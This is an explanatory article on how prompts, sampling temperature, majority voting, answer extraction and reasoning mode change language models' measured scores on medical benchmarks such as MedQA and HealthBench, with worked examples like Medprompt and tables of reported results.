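# How prompting and inference settings change the measured medical performance of language models

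## What a medical benchmark score measures

Researchers test the medical knowledge of language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many of the questions come from medical licensing exams, and the result is usually a single percentage. That percentage can change a lot even when the model stays the same. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a benchmark based on the US licensing exam. The model got 94.7% right when it was shown four possible answers to each question, but 76.5% when the options were hidden and it had to write its own answer. The paper reports a score of 87% for human experts, so Luna scored higher than they did only when it could see the options.

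Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for everything they do to bring out a model's abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the term includes careful prompting, access to outside tools, and generating several answers to keep the best one. Elicitation effort is the work, computing, and trial and error that go into finding and running such settings. One team may use a stock prompt while another spends a month on elicitation, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which team produced it.

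### From prompt to score

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes the usual procedure as prompting a model with hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. The evaluator makes many decisions along the way. Suppose one question describes a man with chest pain and offers four next steps, lettered A to D, and C is marked correct in the answer key.

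Evaluators first choose which questions to include in the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the full MedQA test set, while Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a public record of thirteen models' answers, covers 1,000 questions.

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question, with no solved examples. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of how medical models handle uncertainty, used one that ends "You only need to output the option." A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions before the chest-pain case. A chain-of-thought prompt instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The same study's version calls for reasoning "step by step" but then repeats that the model need only output the option, so a model could follow either instruction. The evaluator may also build a scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and program logic around the model, such as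 a program that sends arithmetic to a calculator. For *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used each benchmark's original prompt if it had one, a community prompt if it didn't, and their own prompt if neither existed.

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one. The program always picks the most probable token when a setting called temperature is 0, and sometimes picks less probable ones when the temperature is higher. Nananukul and Kejriwal set the temperature to 0 for every model. Warner and colleagues used each developer's recommended temperature where there was one, which was 1.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0 for Google's MedGemma 27B. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run so that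 someone else can repeat them. Nananukul and Kejriwal used seed 0 to choose 1,000 questions at random from a larger benchmark.

The evaluator also decides how long the model may write. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, stopped MedGemma after 256 new tokens, while Warner and colleagues allowed their models 32,000. The limit matters most in reasoning mode, a built-in setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in this mode, and it used about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question, including the prompt. A 256-token limit would have cut off most of these replies before the model gave its answer. The computation a model uses to produce a reply is called inference compute, and evaluators usually measure it in tokens. Majority voting uses more inference compute because the evaluator samples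 several replies to the same question and records the most common answer. If five replies to the chest-pain question are C, B, C, C and A, the evaluator records C.

Next, the grader has to extract an answer from the model's reply. The answer format is the form the reply must take, here a single letter, and answer extraction is the rule for finding that letter in the output. Warner and colleagues noticed in early trials that their grader was marking right answers wrong because of formatting. Small models and medically tuned ones ignored the formatting instructions most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to answer briefly. The team rewrote the rule to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both.

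A letter answer is scored 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not, but a free-text answer needs a judge. In Luna's run without options, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each written answer agreed with the key, so the two MedQA runs differed in the grader as well as in the options. Token use also differed. Across all its benchmarks, Luna used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 490 without. Removing four short answer options cannot account for a reduction that large, so the rest of the prompt or the amount of reasoning must also have changed. How much each difference contributed to the 18-point drop in score cannot be determined from the two totals.

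Last, the evaluator averages the results. Luna's 94.7% is 1,205 right answers out of 1,273 questions. Another 1,273 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure because of sampling error, and Nananukul and Kejriwal put the 95% interval at 93.3% to 95.8%. Repeating the same questions with the same settings may also gain or lose a few answers, which is called run-to-run variation. Not every final score is a percentage of right answers. Warner and colleagues rank models by mean win rate, roughly the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged across benchmarks, so a model's score depends on which other models they tested.

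### The score as a function

All of this fits in one expression:

S(m, c, Q, r) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here m is the model, c the settings, Q the set of n questions, r the seed, and gᵢ the grade on question i, which is 0 or 1 in multiple choice. The settings c include everything from the wording of the prompt to the extraction rule. A headline that gives a model "95% on MedQA" specifies m and Q but not c or r. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of what published evaluations disclose, states that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the settings is only a claim about a testing configuration.

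The elicitation gap is the distance between the best score under any known settings and the score under the settings that the evaluator used:

G(m, c) = max S(m, c′, Q, r) − S(m, c, Q, r), with the maximum over all known settings c′

If a model scores 78% with one evaluator's prompt and 85% with the best settings anyone has found, the gap is 7 points. Researchers found a gap like this in GPT-4's MedQA score by changing how they prompted it. These gaps can be large, and the AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

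Nobody can search every setting, so a measured elicitation gap is a lower bound. It can grow when someone finds a better prompt, even though the model has not changed. The maximum score is also easy to inflate. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on the same 1,273 questions and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore tells evaluators to tune their settings on one set of tasks and take the score from another. The comparison should also be limited to different ways of asking for the same thing. Hiding the options from Luna made the exam harder, so it would be odd to call those 18 points an elicitation gap.

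Comparing two models also requires deciding whether both get the same c. In a matched-settings comparison they do, as when Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model an identical prompt. In a best-effort comparison, each model gets the settings that suit it best, after comparable effort to find them. One model might get long reasoning, for example, and the other a few solved examples.

### What low and high scores support

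A low score shows how the model performed under those settings, not whether it could have done better. METR's guidelines, written mainly for tests of autonomous AI agents, divide failures into spurious ones, which a small fix removes, and real ones, which have no obvious fix. Spurious failures include refusals, badly formatted answers, and prompts that lost their instructions to a bug. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not tested them, but they apply fairly well to exams. If the model answers the chest-pain question with "aspirin" and the extraction rule accepts only "C", the resulting zero reflects a fault in the test. Several hundred such zeros would lower the score just as ignorance would, so telling the two apart requires reading the outputs.

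A high score is firmer evidence in one respect, since no model picks 1,205 right answers out of 1,273 by luck, but it may not carry over to ordinary use. Patients don't supply four options, one of them correct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, the average score of their twelve main models on three exam benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Patients also don't describe their cases as completely as an exam question, which normally includes every finding that the answer requires. The same paper cites earlier work in which diagnostic accuracy sometimes dropped to less than a tenth of its original level when researchers turned MedQA cases into step-by-step clinical encounters. Ordinary users' settings also differ from those of a benchmark, and often consist of a single hasty message to whatever model the app provides.

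These benchmarks are public, so a model may have memorized some of the questions during training. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. The gap could come from memorization, or easy questions may simply be easier both to answer and to guess from their options. Two follow-up checks support the second explanation. AI reviewers judged that 107 of 120 successful reconstructions could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and telling a model which benchmark a question came from did not help it complete the wording. Memorization probably raises scores slightly, but it does not explain scores in the nineties.

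### The benchmarks

**MedQA.** Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 English questions from professional medical exams. Evaluators usually score models on the 1,273 questions in the test set. Each question describes a patient's case and asks about diagnosis or management, now usually with four options. The best method in 2020 scored 36.7%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's runs of September 2026, four models scored between 94.0% and 94.7%, too close to tell apart. Stanford AIMS lists its version as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models. The highest score a model can really earn is somewhat below 100%, because some questions are flawed. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found questions that nobody could answer as written, including one that refers to a photograph of a woman's nails missing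 from the dataset.

**MedMCQA** (2022) contains 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects. Most are four-option questions that test a single fact. The answers to the official test set are not public, so evaluators use the 4,183 validation questions, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did, or a sample of them. The best model score on Nananukul and Kejriwal's sample of 1,000 was 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. Some of the gap comes from the questions themselves, since all twelve main models missed the same 48 questions, several of which have garbled text.

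In PubMedQA, the model gets the abstract of a research paper and the question that the paper set out to answer, and must reply yes, no or maybe. Experts labeled 1,000 of these questions, and 500 form the usual test set. Scores have barely risen since 2023, when GPT-4 scored 81.2%. The best model of September 2026 scored 81.6%, and human experts score 78%. All twelve models missed the same 42 questions, many of which involve a dispute over whether a hedged finding counts as yes or maybe, so the practical ceiling is closer to 92% than 100%.

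**The medical part of MMLU.** MMLU is a general four-option exam covering 57 subjects. Medical evaluators usually use six of them, from anatomy to professional medicine, with just under 1,100 questions in total. These six are part of MultiMedQA, an older suite that also contains the three benchmarks above and that Warner and colleagues describe as mostly saturated. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that scores around 95% may have little room to improve. *Medmarks* uses a harder variant, MMLU-Pro-Health, which has 823 questions with up to ten options each.

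OpenAI built **HealthBench** with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, more than 48,000 in total, and assigned points to each criterion. A judge model checks the reply against each criterion separately. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a diabetic woman who fears needles and whose doctor wants her on insulin. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for sending her to a clinician about doses. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A reply that meets all four positive criteria gets 22/22, or 1.0, and one that also invents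 clinical information gets 14/22, or 0.64.

Models score far below the maximum on HealthBench. In December 2025, on a sample of 250 conversations, Inspect Evals measured 0.502 for GPT-5.1 and 0.505 for OpenAI's older o3. The original study gave o3 a score of 0.60, but it used a different judge model and a larger sample. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13 in that study. Their low score may be partly because 39% of the criteria assess completeness and busy doctors write briefly.

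## How prompts change the score

In 2022 researchers began to ask whether prompting alone could make a general model do well on medical exams. BioLinkBERT, a specialized medical model, had scored about 45% on MedQA. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on the same exam. They compared a direct prompt, which asked for the answer at once, with a chain-of-thought prompt, which had the model continue from a cue such as "Let's think step by step" before choosing an option. They tried the standard cue and 29 medical versions of it, including one that added "like a medical expert", and picked five cues for the full comparison.

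The cues made almost no difference on MedQA, where the direct prompt scored 46.0% and the five cues averaged 46.1%. They lowered the average score on the other two benchmarks, from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. The medical cues did not do significantly better than the plain one. A medical expert on the team read 50 of the model's written chains of reasoning. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 86% contained a faulty reasoning step and 74% showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. Telling the model to think step by step might fix careless reasoning, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

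Sampling more answers to each question helped more than adding words to the prompt. In December 2022 the same team gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, five solved examples with explanations, sampled 100 answers to each question and kept the most common one. Codex scored 60.2%, just over the 60% that the paper lists as the human passing score.

Google combined prompting with medical training in its Med-PaLM models. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians wrote the sample reasoning for Med-PaLM's prompts, and that its successor, Med-PaLM 2, used up to 44 model calls per question. The Google teams also tried several strategies on each benchmark and reported the best result. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA. Nori's team, most of them at Microsoft, tested how well GPT-4 could do with no medical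 training beyond what it had learned from general text. Using Medprompt, a prompting method the team published in November 2023, GPT-4 reached 90.2%, the first MedQA score above 90%.

### How Medprompt works

To prepare, Medprompt runs every question in the training set through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It also has GPT-4 write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. Medprompt stores the question with the reasoning if the answer matches the key, and discards the question if it doesn't. This filter removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer but, as the paper acknowledges, keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

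Suppose the test question is the one about the man with chest pain and four possible next steps. The program computes the numbers for his case, retrieves the five most similar stored questions, which might be about other patients with chest pain, and places them before the test question. Each comes with GPT-4's own reasoning and the correct answer. GPT-4 then reasons about the new case in the same style and picks an option. The program repeats this last step five times, shuffling the four options each time, and takes the most common answer. It shuffles them because GPT-4 is slightly more likely to pick options in some positions, whatever they contain. If it picks option A too often, the correct answer is more likely to be chosen in some orders and less likely in others, so voting across orders cancels part of the bias.

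Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* reports GPT-4's score after the team added each component. The last column shows the number of GPT-4 calls per test question, excluding preparation.

| Setting | MedQA score | Gain in points | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone (zero-shot) | 81.7% | – | 1 |
| Random solved examples added | 83.9% | +2.2 | 1 |
| Reasoning added to the examples | 87.3% | +3.4 | 1 |
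| Similar examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 | 1 |
| Five votes with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 | 5 |

GPT-4 got about 233 of 1,273 questions wrong with the plain prompt and about 125 wrong with the full method. The model was the same throughout, so the plain prompt left an elicitation gap of at least 8.5 percentage points.

The gains from individual steps are less certain than the total gain. The components overlap, so adding them in a different order would divide the credit differently, and Nori and colleagues call their breakdown a reasonable approximation. In their text, shuffled voting adds 2.2 points, but in the table above it adds 1.8. The higher figure matches a larger version with 20 examples and 11 votes, which scored 90.6%. The baseline also varies, since GPT-4 with five examples scores 81.4% in their main results, 2.5 points below the figure for random examples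 in the breakdown.

Medprompt's call count somewhat understates the computation it needs. It uses five calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2, but GPT-4 first had to write at least one explanation for each of the roughly 10,200 questions in MedQA's training set. Spread over the test set, that adds about eight calls per question, more than the five used for voting. A hospital that used the method on millions of questions could ignore these extra calls because they are made only once.

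*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* compared expert-written and model-written reasoning in prompts. GPT-4 was given five fixed examples, either with reasoning that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 or with reasoning that GPT-4 had written itself. It scored 83.8% with the experts' reasoning, about the same as with random examples and no reasoning, and 86.9% with its own. In one example, a marathon runner has rib pain, and the question is which muscle could help correct it. The expert notes in one line that only one of the listed muscles attaches to the relevant ribs. GPT-4 first names the main muscle involved, notes that it is not an option, and then explains why the muscle attached to those ribs is the best of the four choices. The paper suggests that longer, more detailed steps may suit the model better, but it did not test that explanation.

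### Guarding against a prompt that fits the test

To check that they were not fitting the prompt to particular questions, Nori's team randomly set aside 20% of each benchmark before they began and did not use it until the end. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the finished method scored 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the ones they had set aside. If the prompt had been fitted to the questions they worked with, the score on the set-aside questions should have been lower.

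The team also tried Medprompt on two sets of nursing questions and six exams in other subjects, among them law, accounting and philosophy. It beat the plain prompt by 7.3 points on average, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks, so its gains are not limited to medical exams. Neither this test nor the one on a hidden fifth of a public benchmark rules out that GPT-4 had seen the questions during training, since questions hidden from the person writing the prompt may still be in the training data.

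### The arithmetic of voting

Voting can lower a score as well as raise it. Take a question with two options, and suppose that on each attempt the model picks the right one with probability p, independently of its other attempts. Five votes produce the right answer when at least three of them are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes. With p = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683, so voting raises accuracy on the question from 60% to 68%. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, so it can also lower accuracy. With p = 0.4 the sum is 0.317, and accuracy falls from 40% to 32%.

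Whether voting raises a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions. On an exam with 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, the expected score is 54 out of 100 with single answers and about 57 with five votes. With 50 of each, the expected gains and losses cancel exactly.

With four options, the right answer can win the vote without a majority because the wrong votes may split. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, five votes raise the chance that the right answer wins to 51%, with ties broken at random. But if the model picks one tempting wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the kind of answer medical exam writers work hard to produce, five votes lower the chance from 40% to 32%.

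In practice, majority voting helps much less than the formula suggests. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on MedQA before voting and 90.2% with it. If each of its five attempts at a question had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. But the attempts come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge, and in Medprompt they also share the same five examples. When a question requires a fact that GPT-4 lacks, all five attempts are likely to be wrong. Shuffling the options and sampling at a higher temperature vary the attempts, but neither adds knowledge.

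Liévin and colleagues found that having InstructGPT vote across several prompts raised its score on one benchmark and lowered it on another. On MedQA, a vote among six prompts, the direct one and five reasoning cues, raised the score from 46.0% to 50.0%. Adding six more prompts that included relevant Wikipedia passages, which gave the model new information, raised it to 53.1%. On PubMedQA, the six-prompt vote scored 70.4%, below the direct prompt's 73.2%. The reasoning cues did badly on that benchmark and probably outvoted the direct prompt, which was the best of the six.

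### The same prompts on other models

The Medprompt results come from one strong model. *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* (Abrantes, 2025), a small study from Portugal, tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 148 questions from the 2023 exam that ranks Portuguese medical graduates for specialty training. Each model answered every question five times under each of five prompts, so the results can show whether a prompt changes the models' ranking or only their scores.

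| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| Brief instruction | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Long instruction | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| "Think step by step" | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Model writes its own prompt first | 83.1% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o outscored Llama under every prompt, by about 8 to 11 points. Its lowest score was higher than Llama's highest, so pairing GPT-4o's worst prompt with Llama's best would not change the ranking. Compared with the plain prompt, step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points (four of 148 questions) to GPT-4o's score and nothing to Llama's. In pairwise tests, Abrantes found no significant difference between any two prompts for either model. The most elaborate prompt did worst for both, which suggests that putting more effort into a prompt does not always improve the score.

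The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of prompt. On the 15 psychiatry questions, Llama led under four prompts and tied under the fifth. Fifteen questions are too few to establish that Llama is better at psychiatry, but a different selection of questions would have changed the overall order of the models, which no prompt in the study did.

Smaller models may need different prompts. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, tested Medprompt's components on Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. The model scored 47.4% on MedQA with the plain prompt and 64.0% with an added instruction to think step by step. Adding solved examples lowered its scores. Five random examples without reasoning cut the plain score to 41.7%. With reasoning included, five random examples gave 60.7% and five similar ones 61.3%, both below the step-by-step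 instruction alone. A single similar example gave 57.2%. Shuffled voting added 2 points on a subset of 500 questions, much as it had for GPT-4. The paper suggests that small models get distracted by examples that larger ones can use or ignore. Its methods section refers to the test split, but a footnote refers to more than 14,000 questions, so the exact scores are less certain than the pattern.

The study tested only Llama 3.1 8B, so it can't rank models by itself, but comparing its scores with GPT-4's shows how a shared prompt can favor one model. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 leads Llama by 34 points. Random examples help GPT-4 and hurt Llama, so the lead grows to 42 points. With similar examples and written reasoning, it shrinks to 27. These gaps are rough because different teams ran the two models, but a 15-point change in the lead is large. A prompting method can also fail on a model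 built for medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that both examples and step-by-step prompts lowered MedGemma's accuracy.

When models' scores are closer together, prompts can change their ranking. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used HELM, a Stanford framework behind several public leaderboards, to rerun six models with better prompts on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. When each model got its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

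The clearest medical example is MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's note and calculates a clinical value. With HELM's usual prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.0% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%. Each score has a margin of about 3 points, so the order of the best scores means little, but o3-mini's 13-point lead had disappeared. The usual prompt probably put Claude at a disadvantage because Claude, as tested here, worked through the calculation before answering only when asked to, while o3-mini does so whatever the prompt says.

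Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced most of the benefit, raising the average score across all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two programs that automatically searched for better examples and instructions reached at most 66.3%. Aali and colleagues conclude that once a model is reasoning, the rest of the prompt matters much less. This fits GPT-4's results on MedQA, where reasoning gave the largest single gain, but not those of Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell by several points when examples were added, even with reasoning.

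### Changes that should not matter

All of Medprompt's steps give the model extra help, such as solved cases, room to reason or more attempts. If they raise the score, that suggests the model can do better with more help. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" provides no extra help, so if that changes the score, either the model is too sensitive to wording or the test is measuring something besides medical knowledge.

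In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 200 medical questions in ten ways. Some versions expanded abbreviations, some replaced clinical terms with everyday language and others rearranged the sentences. To keep the meaning fixed, they used software to check that each version and the original implied each other, and then two AI judges and a clinician reviewed the remaining ones. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed.

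The study tested 16 open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On average, a rewording changed the model's answer between 7% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Recasting the question itself was among the most disruptive changes, and swapping abbreviations was among the mildest. Medical training did not reliably make a model's answers more consistent. Each answer was read directly from the model's probabilities, without random sampling, so the wording alone caused these changes.

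Some of the fragility arose because the team had compressed the models to save memory. At full precision, the share of unstable questions for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20% to 12% on one of the two benchmarks and stayed at 26% on the other.

Changes in individual answers do not necessarily change the score. A model that loses ten correct answers to a rewording and gains ten others has the same score as before. Alkaeed and colleagues compared each of the 16 models with itself, so their comparison does not show whether rewording would change the ranking. The models' MedQA scores on the original wording ranged from 29% to 72%, so the best and worst models would not switch places, but models a few points apart could.

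Careless wording seems to lower scores less than one might expect. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, and deleted words in three health-related tasks. In 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and alteration, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. Deleting words lowered performance most, but it removes information, so it belongs with changes to the question rather than changes to its wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also reports small drops after rewording, but it adds little because it used only 100 samples, older models, and measures such as the similarity of the reply to a reference text. Neither study was designed to show whether rewording a test would change how models rank.

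Layout can matter even when the wording stays the same. Aali and colleagues tried one prompt that kept HELM's instruction and changed only the template around it. On HeadQA, a medical exam benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91.2% to 88.7% and o3-mini rose from 89.3% to 90.9%, which put o3-mini ahead. The margins of error are about 2 points each, so the change in order could be due to chance, but a leaderboard would have shown either order without that caveat.

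The most extreme results come from a general benchmark, MMLU. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30, including commas, question marks and line breaks. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B still varied by 16 points.

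Su and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can put any model in the lead by choosing the character that separates the examples, but their full results for these three small models support a narrower claim. When every model gets the same character, Gemma leads with a line break and Qwen with an exclamation mark, but Llama never leads. Llama comes first only if the evaluator gives its rivals a worse character. Adding one sentence that told the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen's average by 14 points, which suggests that much of the loss occurred because the model failed to detect where one example ended and the next began.

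GPT-4o's score varied even more, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?". But it scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters, so the other three account for most of the range. The researchers could not read GPT-4o's answer probabilities, so they used a text filter to extract the chosen letter from its replies, and they had to rewrite the filter after the first one failed. If a separator changes how GPT-4o phrases its answer, a filter can miss correct answers and lower the measured score.

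Crude rules for extracting answers from models' replies may explain a good part of the reported sensitivity to prompts. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites 2023 research in which accuracy varied by up to 76 points across equivalent formats. It also cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who traced much of this kind of variation to such rules. When Hua's team had a language model judge the replies instead, the models ranked in much the same order across prompts.

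## How reasoning mode and inference compute change the score

Medprompt used solved examples and written-out steps to get GPT-4 to reason, and took a vote across repeated answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that lead to good results) to train the model to write a chain of reasoning before every reply, so evaluators no longer had to ask for one.

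The Microsoft researchers behind Medprompt tested the new model, o1-preview, the same year. *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports that it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt, and credits the model's own reasoning for the gain. The 96.0% comes from running every question 15 times and taking a vote. With a plain zero-shot prompt and no vote, o1-preview scored 94.9%, which is 4.7 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt. Voting added the other 1.1 points, or about 14 questions.

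The team also added parts of Medprompt to o1-preview. The table shows the change in percentage points on three of the six benchmarks they used.

| Added to the plain prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | Japanese licensing exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 94.9% | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| Five random solved examples | −1.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Five similar solved examples | −2.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| More detailed instructions | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
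| Vote among 5 runs | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Vote among 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

Solved examples had raised GPT-4's MedQA score, but they lowered o1-preview's. They still helped o1-preview on the Japanese exam, and examples similar to the test question helped on MedMCQA, so Nori, Usuyama and colleagues slightly overstate their results in *From Medprompt to o1* when they conclude that few-shot prompting hinders the model. Similar examples lowered the average score by about 0.2 points. Microsoft's chart shows a drop of half a point, which matches the results only if MedMCQA is excluded. Examples had become unreliable, and adding them out of habit could reduce the number of correct MedQA answers by 28.

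Voting helped on every benchmark, but it multiplied the cost of a model whose tokens were already about six times as expensive as GPT-4o's. Prompting for extended reasoning instead of a quick response raised the MedQA score from 94.3% to 95.1% and the Japanese exam score from 95.3% to 96.7%, but lowered the MMLU score from 94.9% to 94.7%. Memorization is unlikely to explain the Japanese results, because candidates sat that exam after o1-preview's training cutoff.

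### Four settings that are easy to confuse

"More compute" can refer to any of four settings.

| Setting | What the evaluator changes | With the chest-pain question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | Whether the model reasons before it replies | Off, it answers "C" at once; on, it weighs all four options first |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model tends to reason | At high effort it may check C against A a second time |
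| Total token budget | The most tokens a whole run may use | The program stops the run at 16,000 tokens |
| Number of attempts | How many answers the model gives | Five separate runs, or five successive answers in one run |

An effort setting influences how much a model writes, while a token budget only limits it. Raising the budget doesn't help a model that would have finished anyway, but a budget that is too small can cut off its reasoning. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, observed this in Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which let the user set a budget of thinking tokens. Accuracy on a test of factual questions rose by more than 6 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens, largely because the models often could not finish reasoning within the smaller budget. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further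 gain.

Reasoning effort labels mean different things for different models. *PetriBench* (2026), a non-medical reasoning test, found that models from different families often used very different numbers of tokens at similarly labeled settings. "High" for one developer's model may be closer to "medium" for another's. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on high-risk mental health conversations, therefore compares effort levels only within a model family.

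When a model attempts a question several times, the evaluator must decide which answer counts. It could be the first, the last, the most common or the best, and the same set of answers can get very different scores depending on the choice.

### Turning reasoning on

In late 2026 the Korean internet company NAVER tested several general models with reasoning off and on while developing its own medical model. Its tests included MedXpertQA, a set of difficult licensing and specialty exam questions, and HealthBench Hard, 1,000 HealthBench conversations chosen because even leading models struggle with them. HealthBench scores are out of 100 here.

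| Model | MedQA, off → on | MedXpertQA, off → on | HealthBench Hard, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 → 96.3 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8 → 96.4 | 52.6 → 59.5 | 38.6 → 36.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7 → 95.2 | 30.0 → 51.4 | 21.3 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.1 → 95.1 | 35.9 → 51.1 | 27.5 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.9 → 94.3 | 34.0 → 44.0 | 26.7 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.1 → 94.4 | 53.9 → 58.6 | 22.9 → 23.8 |

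Every model scored higher on both MedQA and MedXpertQA with reasoning on, but the gains varied widely. On MedXpertQA, GLM-5.2 gained 21 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 2. Such differences can change how models rank. On MedQA, Gemma leads GLM by more than 8 points when both run without reasoning, but trails it by about 1 point when both run with it.

The gains on HealthBench Hard were mostly smaller, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by about 2.5 points. A model can work toward the one right answer to an exam question, but a HealthBench reply has to meet many separate criteria, and the model may not think of them all however long it reasons.

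NAVER's own model, KMed-31B, suggests that training can change how much reasoning helps. The company built it from Gemma 4 31B, partly by rewarding replies that met written criteria like those in HealthBench.

| HealthBench Hard | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 0.9 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 51.5 | 9.6 |

Some of the 9.6-point difference in the bottom row may come from training rather than reasoning, because NAVER trained the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of KMed-31B separately, with somewhat different sets of tasks. Some may also come from longer replies, which tend to meet more criteria. Adjusting for length cuts the non-reasoning version's score from 41.9 to 25.3. On the four multiple-choice exams NAVER used, the extra training changed the reasoning version's scores by less than 0.3 points, so the wider gap is specific to the conversation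 tests.

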